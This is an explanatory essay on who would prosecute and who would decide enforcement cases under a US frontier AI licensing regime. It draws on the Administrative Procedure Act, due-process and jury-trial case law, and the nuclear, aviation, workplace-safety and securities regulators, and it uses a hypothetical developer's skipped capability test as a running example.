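# Who prosecutes and who decides in frontier AI licensing

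## The roles in a licensing regime and what US law already requires

Under a frontier AI licensing regime, the law requires a company to get a licence or permit before it trains or releases the most capable AI models. A compute permit covers a stock of computing hardware, or a training run above a set amount of computation. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, described three stages at which a government could require a licence: when a company assembles a large cluster of AI chips, when it trains a model on them, and when it offers the model to users. Smith also compared possible homes for the licensing body, including the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new commission, but did not specify who inside that body would bring a case against a developer and who would decide it.

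Those questions matter because a licence lets officials stop a company's main work, and officials can be mistaken or have something to gain. As of December 2026, no government appears to have revoked a frontier AI licence under a statute written for that purpose. But much of the US law that would govern such a case already exists, in a general statute on agency procedure and in a line of court decisions, some of them very recent.

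### The roles, in one invented case

A hypothetical developer, Halden, holds a federal permit to train one large model. The permit limits computation, names two data centres, and requires the company to stop at fixed points and test the unfinished model for dangerous abilities. With five weeks left in the training run, an engineer reports to the licensing agency that Halden skipped a test and kept training. Halden answers that the permit's wording made that test optional.

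Six jobs arise in a case like this, and the law has to give each of them to someone:

- Writing the rules. Before Halden ever applied, someone chose the tests and the amount of computation above which a company needs a permit. US lawyers call this rulemaking: an agency usually publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and then issues a rule for everyone.
- Investigating. Someone demands the training logs, visits the data centres and interviews the engineer.
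- Prosecuting. Someone judges whether the evidence justifies a case, picks the charges, and argues for a particular sanction.
- Seeking an injunction. A full hearing may end after the run does, so someone may have to ask a judge for an order to stop it. A company that disobeys an injunction faces punishment for contempt of court.
- Deciding. An adjudicator hears both sides, finds whether Halden broke the permit, and suspends the permit, revokes it or leaves it alone.
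- Reviewing. A court or a second body examines the decision. Under de novo review it decides the matter afresh. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review it asks only whether the decision was reasoned and lawful.

An emergency order takes effect immediately, before a full hearing, and combines several of these roles. The official who suspects a danger also decides, for the time being, that it is real.

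The agency could refuse Halden a permit, suspend a permit it already holds, or revoke it, and the law treats these actions differently. A refusal denies a permit to a company that has applied for one but does not yet hold it. A suspension temporarily stops a company from using its permit, and the company may resume if it fixes the problem or wins its case. A revocation ends the permit permanently. Some statutes treat temporary suspension separately. For example, the provision on *Suspension or revocation of licenses* in the agriculture title of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary suspend or revoke a licence after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and covers temporary suspension in a separate subsection.

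Wrongly halting a run and wrongly allowing it harm different people. If the agency wrongly halts Halden's run, it harms Halden, its investors, its staff and the customers waiting for the model. They know they are affected, and Halden can hire lawyers and appeal. If the agency wrongly lets the run continue and the finished model helps someone attack a hospital network, the harm falls on patients who took no part in the hearing and had no reason to ask for one. Most procedural rules in US law protect a licensee against a mistaken halt. A legislator who adds more of them accepts some delay when the danger is real.

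### Three ways to divide the roles

Many US agencies investigate, prosecute and decide cases themselves, but divide the work among separate staff. Investigators and prosecutors sit in one division, hearing officers in another, and the agency's heads make the final decision. The securities regulator can work this way. Mitchell Hamline's *MAP Chapter 3.7* (2015), a chapter on administrative procedure that draws on Minnesota cases, reports that one assistant attorney general commonly represents the agency's staff in a licensing case while a different one advises the board or commissioner on the final decision, because a single lawyer doing both would create an appearance of bias. This arrangement keeps scarce experts in one place and can move quickly. Its weakness is that the agency's heads may approve a charge and later judge it.

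Under split enforcement, one agency brings cases and another decides them, as in US workplace-safety law. Halden's judge would then have no part in deciding whether to charge it. The drawback is that a second body also needs to understand training runs and dangerous-capability tests, and it may interpret the rules differently from the agency that wrote them.

Legislators can also leave the decision to a court. The agency, or a government lawyer acting for it, sues Halden, and a judge decides whether Halden keeps its permit. A federal judge has life tenure and a protected salary, which no agency adjudicator can match. But judges are generalists, and a full trial can outlast the training run in dispute. Much would therefore depend on whether the government could get a preliminary injunction in the first days.

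Real systems mix these arrangements. In the 1970s, Wisconsin's medical board could suspend a doctor's licence for a few months on its own authority, but had to refer revocation cases to a prosecutor. The constitutional challenge to that system led to the leading US decision on combined roles.

### What the Administrative Procedure Act requires

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 is the general US statute on how federal agencies make rules and decide cases. Its definitions, reprinted in LSU's *adlaw 2015s exam Statutory Supplement* (2015), are broad enough to cover a compute permit. A "license" includes any agency permit, and "licensing" includes refusing, suspending or revoking one. The Act treats licensing as adjudication rather than rulemaking. Under section 559 of the U.S. Code title *Government Organization and Employees*, a later statute overrides the Act's procedures only if it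 does so expressly, so Congress could exempt an AI regulator only by saying so in the statute.

Section 554(d) of the same title of the U.S. Code requires the separation of functions. An employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, or advise those who do, except as a witness or counsel in public proceedings. The official who presides at the hearing may not work under the supervision of investigators or prosecutors, and may not consult anyone on a disputed fact unless all parties have notice and a chance to take part. So the staff lawyer who drafted the charges against Halden could argue them at the hearing but could not help write the decision.

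Section 554(d) has exceptions, and for AI licensing they are large. It does not bind "the agency or a member or members of the body comprising the agency". The commissioners who voted to charge Halden could therefore hear the appeal from the hearing officer's decision, and the Act would not stand in their way. Applications for initial licences are exempt as well. Staff who looked into an applicant's security record could advise the official who rules on the application. The U.S. Code lightens the decision procedure for initial licences too: the agency may issue a tentative decision in place of a hearing officer's, and may skip even that step if it finds on the record that its work unavoidably requires speed. If a statute required a new permit for every large training run, a developer might spend most of its time as an applicant for initial licences, with the weaker protection. (A further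 exception covers the rates, facilities and practices of public utilities and carriers.)

These requirements apply only where another statute requires the agency to decide "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". A licensing law with those words triggers the separation rule, but one that merely allows the agency to revoke a permit "for good cause" probably does not. Looser phrases such as "after a hearing" are likely to lead to litigation over whether Congress meant to require the full procedure. A drafter who wants to separate prosecutors from decision-makers within an AI agency should use the full "on the record" wording or write the separation directly into the bill.

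Even with the formula in place, section 554 excludes several kinds of case, three of which could matter for frontier AI. It does not cover matters that a court will later try afresh on both law and facts. It also does not cover decisions that "rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections", and an agency that revoked a permit solely because a model failed a dangerous-capability test could argue that this exclusion applied. Finally, it does not cover the conduct of military or foreign affairs functions, and a government might invoke that exclusion for a model it regards as a weapon or an export problem.

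In an on-the-record case, the Act also bars private discussion of the merits between interested people outside the agency and any commissioner, hearing officer or other person likely to take part in the decision. An official who receives such a message must put it on the public record. If Halden knowingly broke the rule, the agency could require it to show why it should not lose the case for doing so. The rule would also bar a rival laboratory from privately giving these officials reasons to revoke Halden's permit.

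Section 558(c) protects licence holders before proceedings begin, even if the licensing statute does not require a hearing on the record. An agency may lawfully withdraw, suspend or revoke a licence only if, before opening proceedings, it gave the licensee written notice of the facts or conduct that might justify doing so and an opportunity "to demonstrate or achieve compliance". Halden would get a letter about the missed test and a chance to prove that it had complied or to run the test now. These requirements do not apply in cases of wilfulness or where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". A regulator of frontier AI would probably cite safety in nearly every serious case. Even then, the licensee would lose only the notice and the chance to comply, and would keep any right to a hearing.

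### When a developer has a right to its permit

The Constitution also forbids the government to take property without due process of law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines what this could mean for permits to train and release models. Mark and Scher support such restrictions. Mark was a research fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Scher is on the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. They consider the due-process obstacles minor, provided that the law states clearly when a developer's entitlement begins.

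Mark and Scher start from *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). A Wisconsin state university declined to renew a teacher's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that the teacher, David Roth, had no right to a hearing, because his contract entitled him to only one year of employment. To claim due process, a person needs "a legitimate claim of entitlement", not just a hope. On that reasoning, a company that has only applied for a training permit has little to defend, while a company that holds one has a property interest whose length and scope are set by the permit. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to recognise an interest in a model that does not exist yet. They still expect lawsuits over the money a developer has spent on code, data and architecture before training starts, and they advise legislators to define what a developer may expect before, during and after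 the term of a licence.

They also suggest permits that lapse unless the holder renews them in time, so that no one acquires an indefinite entitlement. Section 558(c) limits how much that would achieve in a federal scheme. If the holder of a licence for a continuing activity makes a timely and sufficient application for renewal, the licence does not expire until the agency has finally decided the application. An agency therefore could not end Halden's permit by failing to act on such an application.

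Once an entitlement exists, the next issue is when the hearing must take place. *Bell v. Burson* (1971) concerned a Georgia law that suspended the licence and registration of any uninsured driver involved in an accident, unless the driver posted security for possible damages. Georgia held no hearing on fault beforehand. Because the scheme depended on liability, the Supreme Court required the state to establish a reasonable possibility of liability before it took the licence away. Mark and Scher infer that a developer may be entitled to a hearing on its own fault before it loses a permit. They are less sure about a permit that depends on something other than fault. If Halden had done every test correctly but the agency wanted to stop the run because the model was far more capable than expected, *Bell* would give little guidance.

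Courts weigh such questions with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They consider the importance of the private interest, the risk of a wrong result and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the burden of more procedure. In emergencies the balance can favour acting first. The Supreme Court has allowed officials to seize diseased food, collect taxes and take enemy property in wartime without a prior hearing. Mark and Scher argue that uncontrollable AI is more dangerous than bad food or late taxes, and that courts would therefore probably let an agency terminate a licence before the developer has been fully heard. No court has ruled on the point. The main dispute would be over how dangerous Halden's model is, and a court asked to excuse the hearing would have to take the agency's estimate partly on trust, whereas a food inspector can show a judge the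 spoiled meat.

Mark and Scher write that a developer that loses permits more often than its rivals could claim that officials singled it out without any rational basis. They expect such claims to fail as long as the regulator keeps a record of each company's non-compliance.

### When the accuser is also the judge

Due process also requires an impartial decision-maker, but the Supreme Court has generally allowed agencies to both investigate and decide. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee. The board held a closed investigative hearing, which Larkin's lawyer attended without the right to cross-examine witnesses. It then announced a contested hearing at which it would decide whether to suspend his licence. A federal court stopped that hearing, reasoning that the board could not fairly judge charges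 from its own investigation. The board then formally found probable cause to revoke the licence and sent its findings to the Milwaukee County district attorney to start a revocation action.

A unanimous Supreme Court sided with the board, holding that combining investigation and adjudication does not by itself violate due process. Larkin needed a specific reason to think the investigation had prejudiced the board's members, and their earlier exposure to the evidence was not such a reason. Their findings of probable cause did not prove that they had prejudged the case either, because decisions to charge and decisions on guilt have different bases and purposes. Congress could therefore let one agency investigate AI developers, charge them and decide whether to suspend their licenses, and a developer would have trouble defeating that design as a whole. The decision is less direct authority for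 letting the agency revoke licenses itself, because Wisconsin had left permanent revocation to an action brought by a prosecutor, but the Court's reasoning does not depend on the sanction being short.

A developer has a better chance when it challenges a particular official. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit decided *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* in 1970. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, had charged a chain of schools with deceptive advertising. According to Quimbee's summary, a hearing examiner heard 52 witnesses over 16 days and wrote a 93-page ruling in favour of dismissing the charges. The agency's lawyers appealed to the five commissioners. While the appeal was pending, the chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, gave a speech on deceptive advertising that alluded to claims much like those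 in the case. The commissioners then ruled against the schools, and the appeals court sent the matter back for a decision without Dixon.

The test, as quoted in Quimbee's *Association of National Advertisers, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, is whether a disinterested observer could think that the official had "in some measure prejudged" the facts and law of the dispute before hearing it. The test applies only to adjudication. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit refused to apply it to another FTC chairman, Michael Pertschuk, who had spoken out about children's advertising before the agency began writing rules on it. An official who is writing rules may hold strong public views, and a court will remove that official only on clear and convincing proof that the official's mind is unalterably closed. So the head of an AI agency could tell reporters that large training runs are dangerous and need strict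 limits. But if the same person told them that Halden had cheated on its tests, Halden would have good grounds to demand a different judge.

A financial interest disqualifies a decision-maker more readily than a prior opinion does. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), Alabama's board of optometry, whose members were all in private practice, was about to hear charges against optometrists employed by a chain of shops. If those optometrists had lost their licences, customers would have gone to independent practitioners, including the board members. The Supreme Court accepted the lower court's conclusion that this possible gain disqualified the board. The problem is worse in frontier AI because few people understand large training runs, and many of these experts own shares in a developer, used to work for one or hope to. A licensing panel of experts currently working in the industry would closely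 resemble the Alabama board.

As district attorney, Ronald Castille approved a request for the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Decades later, he sat on Williams's case as chief justice of Pennsylvania. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the Supreme Court held that due process barred him from doing so, because an unconstitutional potential for bias exists when the same person is both accuser and adjudicator. Although the case did not involve an agency, *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings*, a law review article, argues that courts should follow its reasoning instead of *Withrow* on one point: a commissioner who voted to approve charges should not later judge them. Section 554(d) permits a commissioner to do both, and *Withrow* remains the accepted rule for agencies.

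The article's answer to the practical objection is that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial-markets regulator, could work under such a rule. Cases last for years and commissioners leave in the meantime, so the members who hear the appeal are often not those who voted for the charge. The rule would be harder for an AI agency, which might need to decide within weeks, before anyone had left. If the agency had a single head, no colleague could step in. A bill could avoid the difficulty by letting senior staff approve charges, so that the agency's heads stay out of the case until they judge it.

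A developer could raise the same objections to a biased judge whatever the sanction, because none of these four decisions depended on whether the government wanted to impose a fine or take away a licence. *Withrow* and *Gibson* were licensing disputes, *Cinderella* concerned an order to change business practices, and *Williams* was a capital case.

### Why a fine needs a jury and a revocation may not

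The sanction matters a great deal for another right, trial by jury. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves this right in "Suits at common law", meaning civil cases of the kind historically heard by courts of law rather than courts of equity. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the SEC had accused George Jarkesy and his advisory firm of misleading investors in two funds that had raised about $24 million. The agency could have sued in federal court but brought the case in-house, before an administrative law judge, a hearing officer whom it employs. The SEC's final order in 2020 imposed a civil penalty of $300,000 and barred Jarkesy from the securities industry.

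The Supreme Court held that the defendants had a right to a jury. It found the remedy nearly decisive, because civil penalties exist to punish and deter, and historically only courts of law could impose them. The close resemblance between securities fraud and common-law fraud confirmed the result. The Court kept an exception for "public rights", matters such as immigration, customs and public benefits that Congress may give to an agency without a jury. It also distinguished, but did not overrule, *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which had allowed workplace-safety penalties without a jury because the duties involved were unknown to the common law.

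A fine on Halden could fall on either side of that line, depending on the violation. Skipping a capability test halfway through a training run has no obvious common-law equivalent, so an agency would cite *Atlas Roofing*. Hiding a bad test result from the regulator, however, looks like fraud. Any statute that let an AI agency collect fines on its own authority would face years of argument over which side of the line a violation falls on.

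An agency has a stronger legal basis for revoking a licence without a jury than for imposing a civil penalty without one. Revocation takes no money, and orders to stop doing something traditionally came from courts of equity, which sat without juries. The law firm Proskauer, in *Supreme Court Bars SEC Administrative Proceedings for Civil Penalties*, noted that *Jarkesy* on its face covers only civil penalties and might not reach other relief such as injunctions. Jarkesy's ban from the industry resembled the loss of a licence, but the Court based its reasoning on the penalty. The decision does not rule out a developer's argument that an agency revoked its permit purely as punishment. If *Jarkesy* does not cover revocation, which is the likelier reading, the same missed test could lead to a revocation case before a hearing officer and a penalty case before a jury, and the two might disagree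 about what happened.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court showed how an agency may keep a role in imposing fines. The Congressional Research Service, in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), describes penalties that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) imposed in 2024 on mobile carriers for mishandling customers' location data, including about $57 million for AT&T and $80 million for T-Mobile. A carrier could pay and appeal, or refuse and wait to be sued. If it refused, the FCC could not collect the penalty itself. The Justice Department had to sue within five years and prove the case from the beginning, to a jury if the carrier wanted one. AT&T and other carriers paid, then argued that the FCC had denied them a jury. One appeals court agreed and two did not.

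On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's system 8–1. An agency may make initial findings without a jury as long as nothing binds the company before a jury can decide the case. FCC orders met that standard because interest did not accrue, refusal to pay carried no penalty, and the agency's findings had no effect at the later trial. The FCC also could not hold an unpaid order against the company in its other proceedings. Justice Thomas, the lone dissenter, accepted the Seventh Amendment analysis but would have refunded the carriers' payments because they had believed they had to pay.

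That last limit on the FCC would constrain an AI licensing agency, which would naturally want to count an unpaid fine against Halden when the company next applied for a permit. If a statute allowed that, the fine would have an effect before any jury had considered it, and the licensing scheme might lose the feature that saved the FCC's scheme. The agency would presumably have to prove the underlying conduct again in the permit case.

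The ruling also gives more influence to the Justice Department, which could decline to sue after an agency had found a violation. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can give an agency authority to bring such cases itself. It also reads the decision as offering some support for a design in which the accused company chooses between the agency's hearing and a federal court.

### Deciders whom the President can dismiss

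Congress long tried to protect commissions from political pressure by letting the President remove their members only for specified causes, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved that protection for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

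The majority held that officials who exercise the President's executive power must be removable by him at will, and it treated nearly every role in a licensing case as executive, including issuing binding rules, investigating businesses and deciding cases against them in-house. The power to choose whether to sue, and for what, "may not be cleaved off from the Executive Branch". This applies whether the case ends in a fine or a revocation. If Congress created an AI licensing commission, the President could very probably dismiss a member for voting to revoke Halden's permit, or for voting to spare it. Giving the commission its own lawyers would free it from the Justice Department but leave it under the President. *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term Means*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, quotes Justice Gorsuch's concurrence, which says that "the ability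 to judge disputes in-house remains" but is now under the White House.

Split enforcement therefore loses some of its value. A separate review commission would still keep the prosecutor's staff away from the decision, but its members would decide cases inside the executive branch, so by the majority's logic the President could probably remove them too. The Court declined to rule on specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, where judges have protected terms. A licensing tribunal on that model might survive, although the dissent questioned why such courts should, given that the majority counts adjudication within the executive branch as executive power. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), adds that the decision may also affect administrative law judges, who would preside at Halden's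 hearing. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors, relying on the central bank's distinct history, which a new AI agency would not share.

Ordinary federal judges are unaffected, which strengthens the case for sending revocations to court. Congress also keeps its power over procedure. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, so the separation rule in section 554(d) and the warning in section 558(c) still apply. Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. On a commission balanced between the parties, a supermajority rule would force the President's appointees to win over at least one member of the other party before revoking Halden's permit. It would also let a few members block the revocation until the five weeks ran out.

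## How nuclear, aviation, workplace and securities regulators divide the roles

Four older US regulators divide these roles in two ways. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission both prosecute and decide cases, with separate staff for each role. In aviation and workplace safety, one agency brings the case and a different agency decides it.

| Field | Who brings the case | Who hears it first | Who reviews that decision |
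|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | NRC staff | A licensing board inside the NRC | The NRC's commissioners, then an appeals court |
| Aviation | Federal Aviation Administration | A judge at the National Transportation Safety Board | The Board's members, then a court |
| Workplace safety | Labor Department | A judge at a separate review commission | The commission's members, then an appeals court |
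| Securities | SEC staff, with the commissioners' approval | An SEC judge or a federal court | The SEC's commissioners, then an appeals court; or an appeals court directly |

Workplace-safety cases usually end in fines and orders to remove a hazard, not in the loss of a licence, but they show most clearly how enforcement can break down when one body prosecutes and another decides.

### Nuclear power: separate staff in one agency

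The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and the use of radioactive materials. When its staff accuse a licensee of breaking the rules, they appear at the hearing as a party. They file papers and question witnesses, and the ruling can go against them.

The case goes to a licensing board, usually three people from a standing panel. Under the Atomic Energy Act, one member must know how to conduct a legal proceeding, and the other two must have technical or other suitable qualifications. The losing side can ask the NRC's commissioners to review the board's decision and then go to a federal appeals court. If an AI agency copied this design, an engineer who understood training runs could help decide Halden's case instead of only testifying in it.

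Much like the Administrative Procedure Act, the NRC's hearing rules have long limited private contact with the judges and commissioners by outsiders and by the staff who investigate or argue a case. The commissioners normally supervise these same staff and rely on their advice.

The NRC's own rules matter more here than an agency's rules would elsewhere. The Atomic Energy Act requires "a hearing" but not one "on the record", so the NRC has argued that most of its licensing hearings do not need the full formal procedure of the Administrative Procedure Act. An AI agency with a similar statute could end up writing its own limits on private contacts and later loosening them.

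The NRC can also stop a licensee immediately under 10 CFR 2.202 (section 2.202 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations). Normally the staff serve an order that sets out the charges, and the licensee can demand a hearing before the order takes effect. The staff may make the order effective at once if they find that public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or that the violation was wilful. The licensee must then obey the order while it challenges it.

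A licensee can ask the presiding officer (the judge or board in charge of the hearing) to lift the order's immediate effect. It must argue that the order lacks adequate evidence and rests, in the words of an earlier version of the NRC rule, on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". It must also give specific reasons and attach affidavits or other evidence. Adequate evidence is a low standard, close to the probable cause that police need for an arrest.

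The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) clarified who has the burden of proof in these challenges and when the presiding officer may order live testimony. The staff must persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports both the order and its immediate effect. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the staff have five days to answer the licensee's motion. The presiding officer may hear witnesses but may not allow subpoenas or discovery, in which each side obtains the other's documents. Halden could present its own training logs in such a hearing but could not force the agency to hand over the engineer's full report.

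The procedure also favours the staff. If the presiding officer upholds the immediate effect, that is the agency's final decision on the point, but a ruling lifting it goes to the commissioners and has no effect until they act. The commissioners therefore control how long an emergency declared by their own staff lasts. The rule requires a quick decision but sets no deadline in days.

The staff also have considerable power when they grant licences. Under the rules in the eCFR, their decision on an application takes effect immediately in many proceedings, even while a hearing on it is pending, but they must explain why the public remains safe in the meantime. Decisions on applications to build or operate a reactor do not take effect immediately in this way.

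#### Changes since the 2025 executive order

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC says the order directs it to complete licensing actions within 12 to 18 months or faster, and that contested hearings have historically run well past those limits. In November 2025 the agency rescinded some of its procedural rules. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025), reported that the NRC believed these rules either conflicted with statutes or duplicated statutes and other binding regulations.

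The agency has since changed its mandatory hearings, which the Atomic Energy Act requires for certain reactor licences even when nobody objects. The commissioners used to hold these hearings after the staff had finished their technical review, to confirm that the review was adequate. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026) describes a plan to move them towards the start of the process. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) notes the new emphasis on early public participation. A companion rule, the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), took effect on May 15, 2026. An early hearing may bring out public concerns while the staff can still act on them, but the commissioners cannot use it to check a review that the staff have not finished.

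In March 2026, the NRC separately proposed changes to contested hearings, in which someone challenges an application. *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) would reduce discovery, speed up appeals and prevent late challenges from needlessly delaying a licensing decision. Independent legal and technical judges would still preside, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026). The law firm Orrick, in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), called the proposal a meaningful improvement but said the results would depend on how the agency carried it out.

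These changes mostly concern how quickly applicants get licences. Enforcement has continued at about its earlier pace. Morgan Lewis counts 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025, compared with 73 in 2024. The NRC case suggests that an administration can put pressure on the licensing side of an agency by giving its independent judges less time, without abolishing them.

### Aviation: a second agency, with deadlines

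The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues certificates to pilots, mechanics and airlines. It leaves many safety checks to private parties, but it decides for itself whether to suspend or revoke a certificate. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an agency best known for investigating crashes. The NTSB does not issue certificates and is independent of the FAA.

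In an ordinary case, an appeal suspends the FAA's order, so a pilot can keep flying until the Board decides. Emergency cases follow a faster procedure under section 44709 of title 49 of the U.S. Code and the Board's own rules:

1. The FAA normally has to tell the holder of its reasons and let the holder respond before it acts. In an emergency it can skip the chance to respond.
2. The FAA issues the order and tells the Board that safety requires it to take effect immediately. The holder must stop flying or operating.
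3. The holder has 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the Board to review whether an emergency exists. The Board has no authority to extend this limit, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Petition for review of Administrator's determination of emergency*. The request also counts as an appeal against the order itself if the holder has not filed one.
4. The Board must rule within five days after the holder files the request. If it finds no emergency, it suspends the order while the appeal continues.
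5. A holder who does not contest the emergency has ten days after the FAA serves the order to appeal against it. The Code of Federal Regulations allows the appeal to take the form of a letter.
6. An NTSB judge holds a hearing on the charges, and either side can appeal to the Board's members. The Board must finish the whole case within 60 days after the holder appeals.
7. The losing holder has 60 days after the Board's order to seek review in court. The FAA can do so only if its head decides that the order will significantly harm the agency's work.

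If Halden received an emergency order on a Monday under such a procedure, it would have to object by Wednesday and could expect an answer by the following Monday. It would lose at most a week of its five-week run before learning whether it could resume. The full case could take 60 days, by which time the run was due to have ended. The ruling on the emergency would therefore probably settle whether the run could resume in time, but not whether Halden had skipped the test.

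Congress gave holders this protection in 2000. Until then, the FAA could ground a pilot as an emergency and the Board could hear the charges, but the Board had no procedure for reviewing whether an emergency existed. AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"*, an aviation magazine article, recounts how pilots' unions, airlines and private-flying groups supported the law that created the emergency review. They argued that holders had no due process against an emergency finding and that a quick review would not endanger safety.

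The Board does not have to accept the FAA's findings of fact, and it can replace a suspension or revocation with a civil penalty. For many years, however, it had to follow the FAA's valid interpretations of FAA regulations. The U.S. Code (2009) includes that requirement, which Congress removed in 2012 in the Pilot's Bill of Rights. Every system with separate prosecutors and judges faces the question of whose interpretation should prevail, and the Supreme Court had already answered it for workplace safety.

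### Workplace safety: whose reading of the rules prevails

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, writes safety rules, inspects workplaces and issues citations. The department's lawyers defend those citations, but Congress gave the power to decide disputes over them to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which is independent of the department.

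An employer has 15 working days to contest a citation. If it does, an administrative law judge hears the case, according to OSHRC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget and Justification* (2026). The judge's decision becomes final unless one of the commission's three members directs the full commission to review it. The commission can decide a case only if at least two members vote for the same result.

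The U.S. Supreme Court case *Martin v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1991) arose from a disagreement between the Labor Department and the commission about a regulation. The department had cited CF&I Steel, a Colorado company, because workers exposed to coke-oven emissions had respirators that did not fit properly. The commission rejected the citation because it thought the department had relied on the wrong part of the regulation. Both readings were arguable, and a federal appeals court accepted the commission's.

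The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that courts should defer to the Labor Secretary when the Secretary and the commission offer reasonable but conflicting readings of an ambiguous safety regulation. The Court reasoned that the Secretary writes the rules, so the Secretary's staff are better placed to know the rules' purpose. They also see far more workplaces than the commission, which sees only contested cases. Congress had given the commission a role much like a court's, which was to find facts and check whether the Secretary's reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the Secretary's reading in this case was reasonable.

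*Martin* gives the prosecutor considerable influence in a system meant to separate prosecution from decision. If a statute set up a similar AI tribunal, and Halden's case turned on an ambiguous agency rule about when to test, the tribunal could not simply choose the reading it preferred. But the Court limited its decision to the workplace-safety statute, and later decisions have narrowed deference to agencies' readings of their own rules. Since *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a court must first use every ordinary tool of interpretation and may defer only if the rule is still genuinely ambiguous.

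A legislator could avoid the issue by stating whether the prosecuting agency's or the tribunal's reading of a rule prevails. Giving the agency the final say would let it keep technical rules consistent across cases, but it could also announce an aggressive reading for the first time when it charges a developer. The tribunal would be a neutral interpreter, but developers may get conflicting instructions from the two federal bodies until it rules.

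### A review commission without enough members

The commission lost its quorum in April 2023, according to the National Law Review's *New Challenges Loom for OSHA and OSHRC Amid Quorum Issues* (2025). This was not the first time: it had also lacked one from April 2019 to January 2020. The second vacancy has lasted much longer. Figures from the budget document and from OSHRC's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* show what happened to the cases awaiting the members:

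| Fiscal year (ends September 30) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Cases pending at year's end | 20 | 32 | 33 |
| Average age of pending cases, in months | 12 | 16 | 26 |

The only case resolved in fiscal 2025 ended in a settlement, which did not need the members' votes. By then, 59% of pending cases were more than two years old. Vacancies were common even before 2025. Over five years, the commission had only one member 40% of the time.

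Cynthia Attwood, the commission's last remaining member, left when her term ended on April 27, 2025, and the commission had no members for six months. Jonathan Snare joined in November 2025 and soon became chairman (OSHRC, 2025). Like her, he could not decide cases alone. OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for July 2026* (2026) lists 36 pending cases, with none added or removed that month. The oldest had been waiting since October 2021. OSHRC's *Commissioners' Monthly Docket Report at Close of Business on June 30, 2026* (2026) shows that the parties had long since filed their written arguments.

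The commission's judges kept working throughout the vacancy. In fiscal 2025 they disposed of 1,753 cases, only 23 of them after a hearing, and reduced their own backlog from 1,410 to 1,272. The vacancy barely affected employers that accepted a judge's decision. It caused problems in the small number of cases that a member had sent to the full commission, including disputes in which the members were supposed to set precedent for other cases.

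A lone member could make the delays worse by sending a judge's decision to review, because one member could not complete the review. The case could then neither become final nor move on to a court, as the National Law Review explained. In December 2024 two House Democrats, Bobby Scott and Alma Adams, asked Attwood to stop sending cases to review until the commission was full again. They warned that workers might remain in danger while cases waited, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Democrats Raise Concern for OSHRC Backlog, Judge Vacancies* (2024). Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker-safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025) reported that companies did not have to pay the disputed fines or make the safety changes during the delay.

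Snare might also have to step aside from some of the cases now before him. From February 2025 until he joined the commission, he was the Labor Department's acting or deputy solicitor, and the solicitor's office argues the department's side in OSHA cases. Deciding a case takes two votes, so if the Senate confirmed only one more member, the commission still could not decide any case from which Snare withdrew.

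Other tribunals have had similar trouble. The National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and workers, lost its quorum when President Trump fired a member in January 2025 and regained it in January 2026. The National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026) reports that its regional offices kept investigating some charges during the gap, but the board could not issue final decisions. In May 2026 the administration dismissed a member of the commission that reviews mine-safety citations. According to Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026), this left the commission on course to lose its quorum in August, when two more members' terms were due to expire.

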